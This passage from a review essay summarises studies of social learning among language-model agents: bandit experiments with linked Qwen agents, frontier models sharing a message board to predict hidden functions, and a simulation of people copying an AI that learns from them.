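Jha and colleagues also tried a simpler task with eight fixed skills. In the first comparison, agents that could observe their peers gained access to better skills, while solitary agents had to keep the skill they started with. Most of the observers' advantage disappeared once solitary agents could also pick any of the eight skills, so the first comparison had overstated the gain from observation.

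### A small model and an option that always pays

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, did find a clear gain in a much simpler bandit. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with only 7 billion parameters, played for 20 rounds. A safe option paid 10. The other option always paid 24, an amount the agents did not know, and cost 8 to choose, for a net payoff of 16. Because the amount was the same for every agent, exploring was a public good.

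By default, each agent saw its own history and the best reward that any agent had found. The researchers then added links, up to a maximum of 90, that let agents see each other's past choices but not their payoffs. With all 90 links, every agent could see every other agent's choices. Total reward, with later rounds counting slightly less, was 1,823 without links and 2,031 with all 90. All 12 runs with 90 links earned more than any run without links.

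Ten agents that always chose the unknown option would get a perfect score of 2,053, and ten that always played safe would score 1,283. The links therefore closed about 90% of the gap between the isolated agents' score and a perfect one. But an agent could get a perfect score without links, because one pull shows that the unknown option is worth 16, and a competent player would never go back to the safe one after that. The isolated agents fell short because the model was poor at using information it already had, and seeing others choose the unknown option evidently made it more likely to do the same.

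The unknown option was also the better one in every run, as the risky arm was in Xi and Toyokawa's simulations, so anything that led agents to choose it more often would have raised rewards. If its reward had been 12 instead of 24, it would have been worth only 4, and the same links might have spread a bad choice. Ilami and Heydari note that they tested a single model, and the links might help a more capable one much less.

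### Stronger models with a message board

The models in Jha and colleagues' bandit were small by current standards. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, tested 13 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on a different kind of search problem. Each group consisted of five copies of one model, all trying to predict the outputs of the same eight hidden mathematical functions. Each agent could test eight inputs per function before writing a program to predict the rest. Some groups had a shared message board, and agents in the others worked alone. The instructions mentioned the board but did not tell agents to use it or cooperate.

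Three models gained substantially from the board. A score of 0.5 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Google's Argon 4 scored 0.629 in isolation and 0.943 with the board, so its average squared error fell from about 0.59 to 0.06. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gained about 0.1. The other models gained little or nothing, and several, including three of Anthropic's four, posted no messages.

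In the exchanges that Eichhorn and colleagues examined, Argon's agents started coordinating earlier than the others. One agent asked the rest to hold off on testing, and the group then divided the inputs among themselves. Astra's agents shared their results after they had used seven of their eight tests, which left little to coordinate. Both groups pooled data, but Argon's agents also avoided duplicate tests, as the five gamblers could have done by splitting one full trial of the machines between them.

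The gains for Sol and Astra were largest when agents had 8 or 16 tests per function. They mostly disappeared at 32 tests, when an agent could solve most of the problem alone. They were also small at 4 tests, where help should have been most valuable but agents often asked for general advice rather than for each other's data.

These results are the best evidence that strong language models can gain from each other without instructions to cooperate, but the task lacked the conflict between exploring and earning reward that makes a bandit difficult. Only the final program counted, so testing never reduced an agent's reward. Agents faced no penalty for posting, and one agent's success took nothing from another. Test results were exact, so a peer's test was as good as one's own. Eichhorn and colleagues did not compare the groups at equal numbers of tokens, so some of the gain could have come from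 extra computation. It is still unknown whether Argon, Sol or Astra would do better with peers than alone on a bandit, where each trial of a poor arm gives up reward.

### People who copy an AI that copies them

People increasingly ask AI systems instead of each other, and those systems learned much of their information from people. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) models this loop with 1,000 simulated people in a slowly changing world. Each person could learn alone, with about a 63% chance of finding the right behaviour, or copy another person or an AI without penalty. After every step, the AI updated to match the population.

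At equilibrium, average success with the AI was the same as in a population that only learned alone, even when copying the AI was easier or more reliable than copying people. The AI was right exactly as often as the average person, so asking it was no better than copying somebody at random, and Rogers's argument applied unchanged. Blocking access to the AI whenever people would do better alone made them rely on it much less, but did not raise average success.

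Success did rise when people could check the AI's answer and work the problem out themselves if it was wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time and a person alone 63%, someone who does this is right 1 − 0.20 × 0.37 ≈ 93% of the time. This strategy is the critical learning of Enquist and colleagues, and it depends on the same assumption, that people can always recognise a wrong answer.

Collins and colleagues then assumed that using AI weakens people's own skills. Each time people copied the AI, their chance of succeeding alone fell by a tenth, so seven uses more than halved it. If the AI was the only source to copy from, even people who checked its answers ended up worse off than they would have been without this loss of skill. If they could also copy other people, with some penalty, the population gradually moved away from the AI and its success rate stayed high. These outcomes depend on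 the assumed rate of loss, which Collins and colleagues did not estimate from data.

In the final variant, the AI could learn from the world as well as from people. This fits current systems better than an AI that only learns from its users. Jha and colleagues, for example, mention the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI coordinated to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. The simulated population did much better when the AI's own learning took few resources and usually succeeded. When it took few resources but was often wrong, the population did worse unless people checked the answers. Checking is hardest when the AI knows more than the person asking, which is also when that person could gain the most from copying it.
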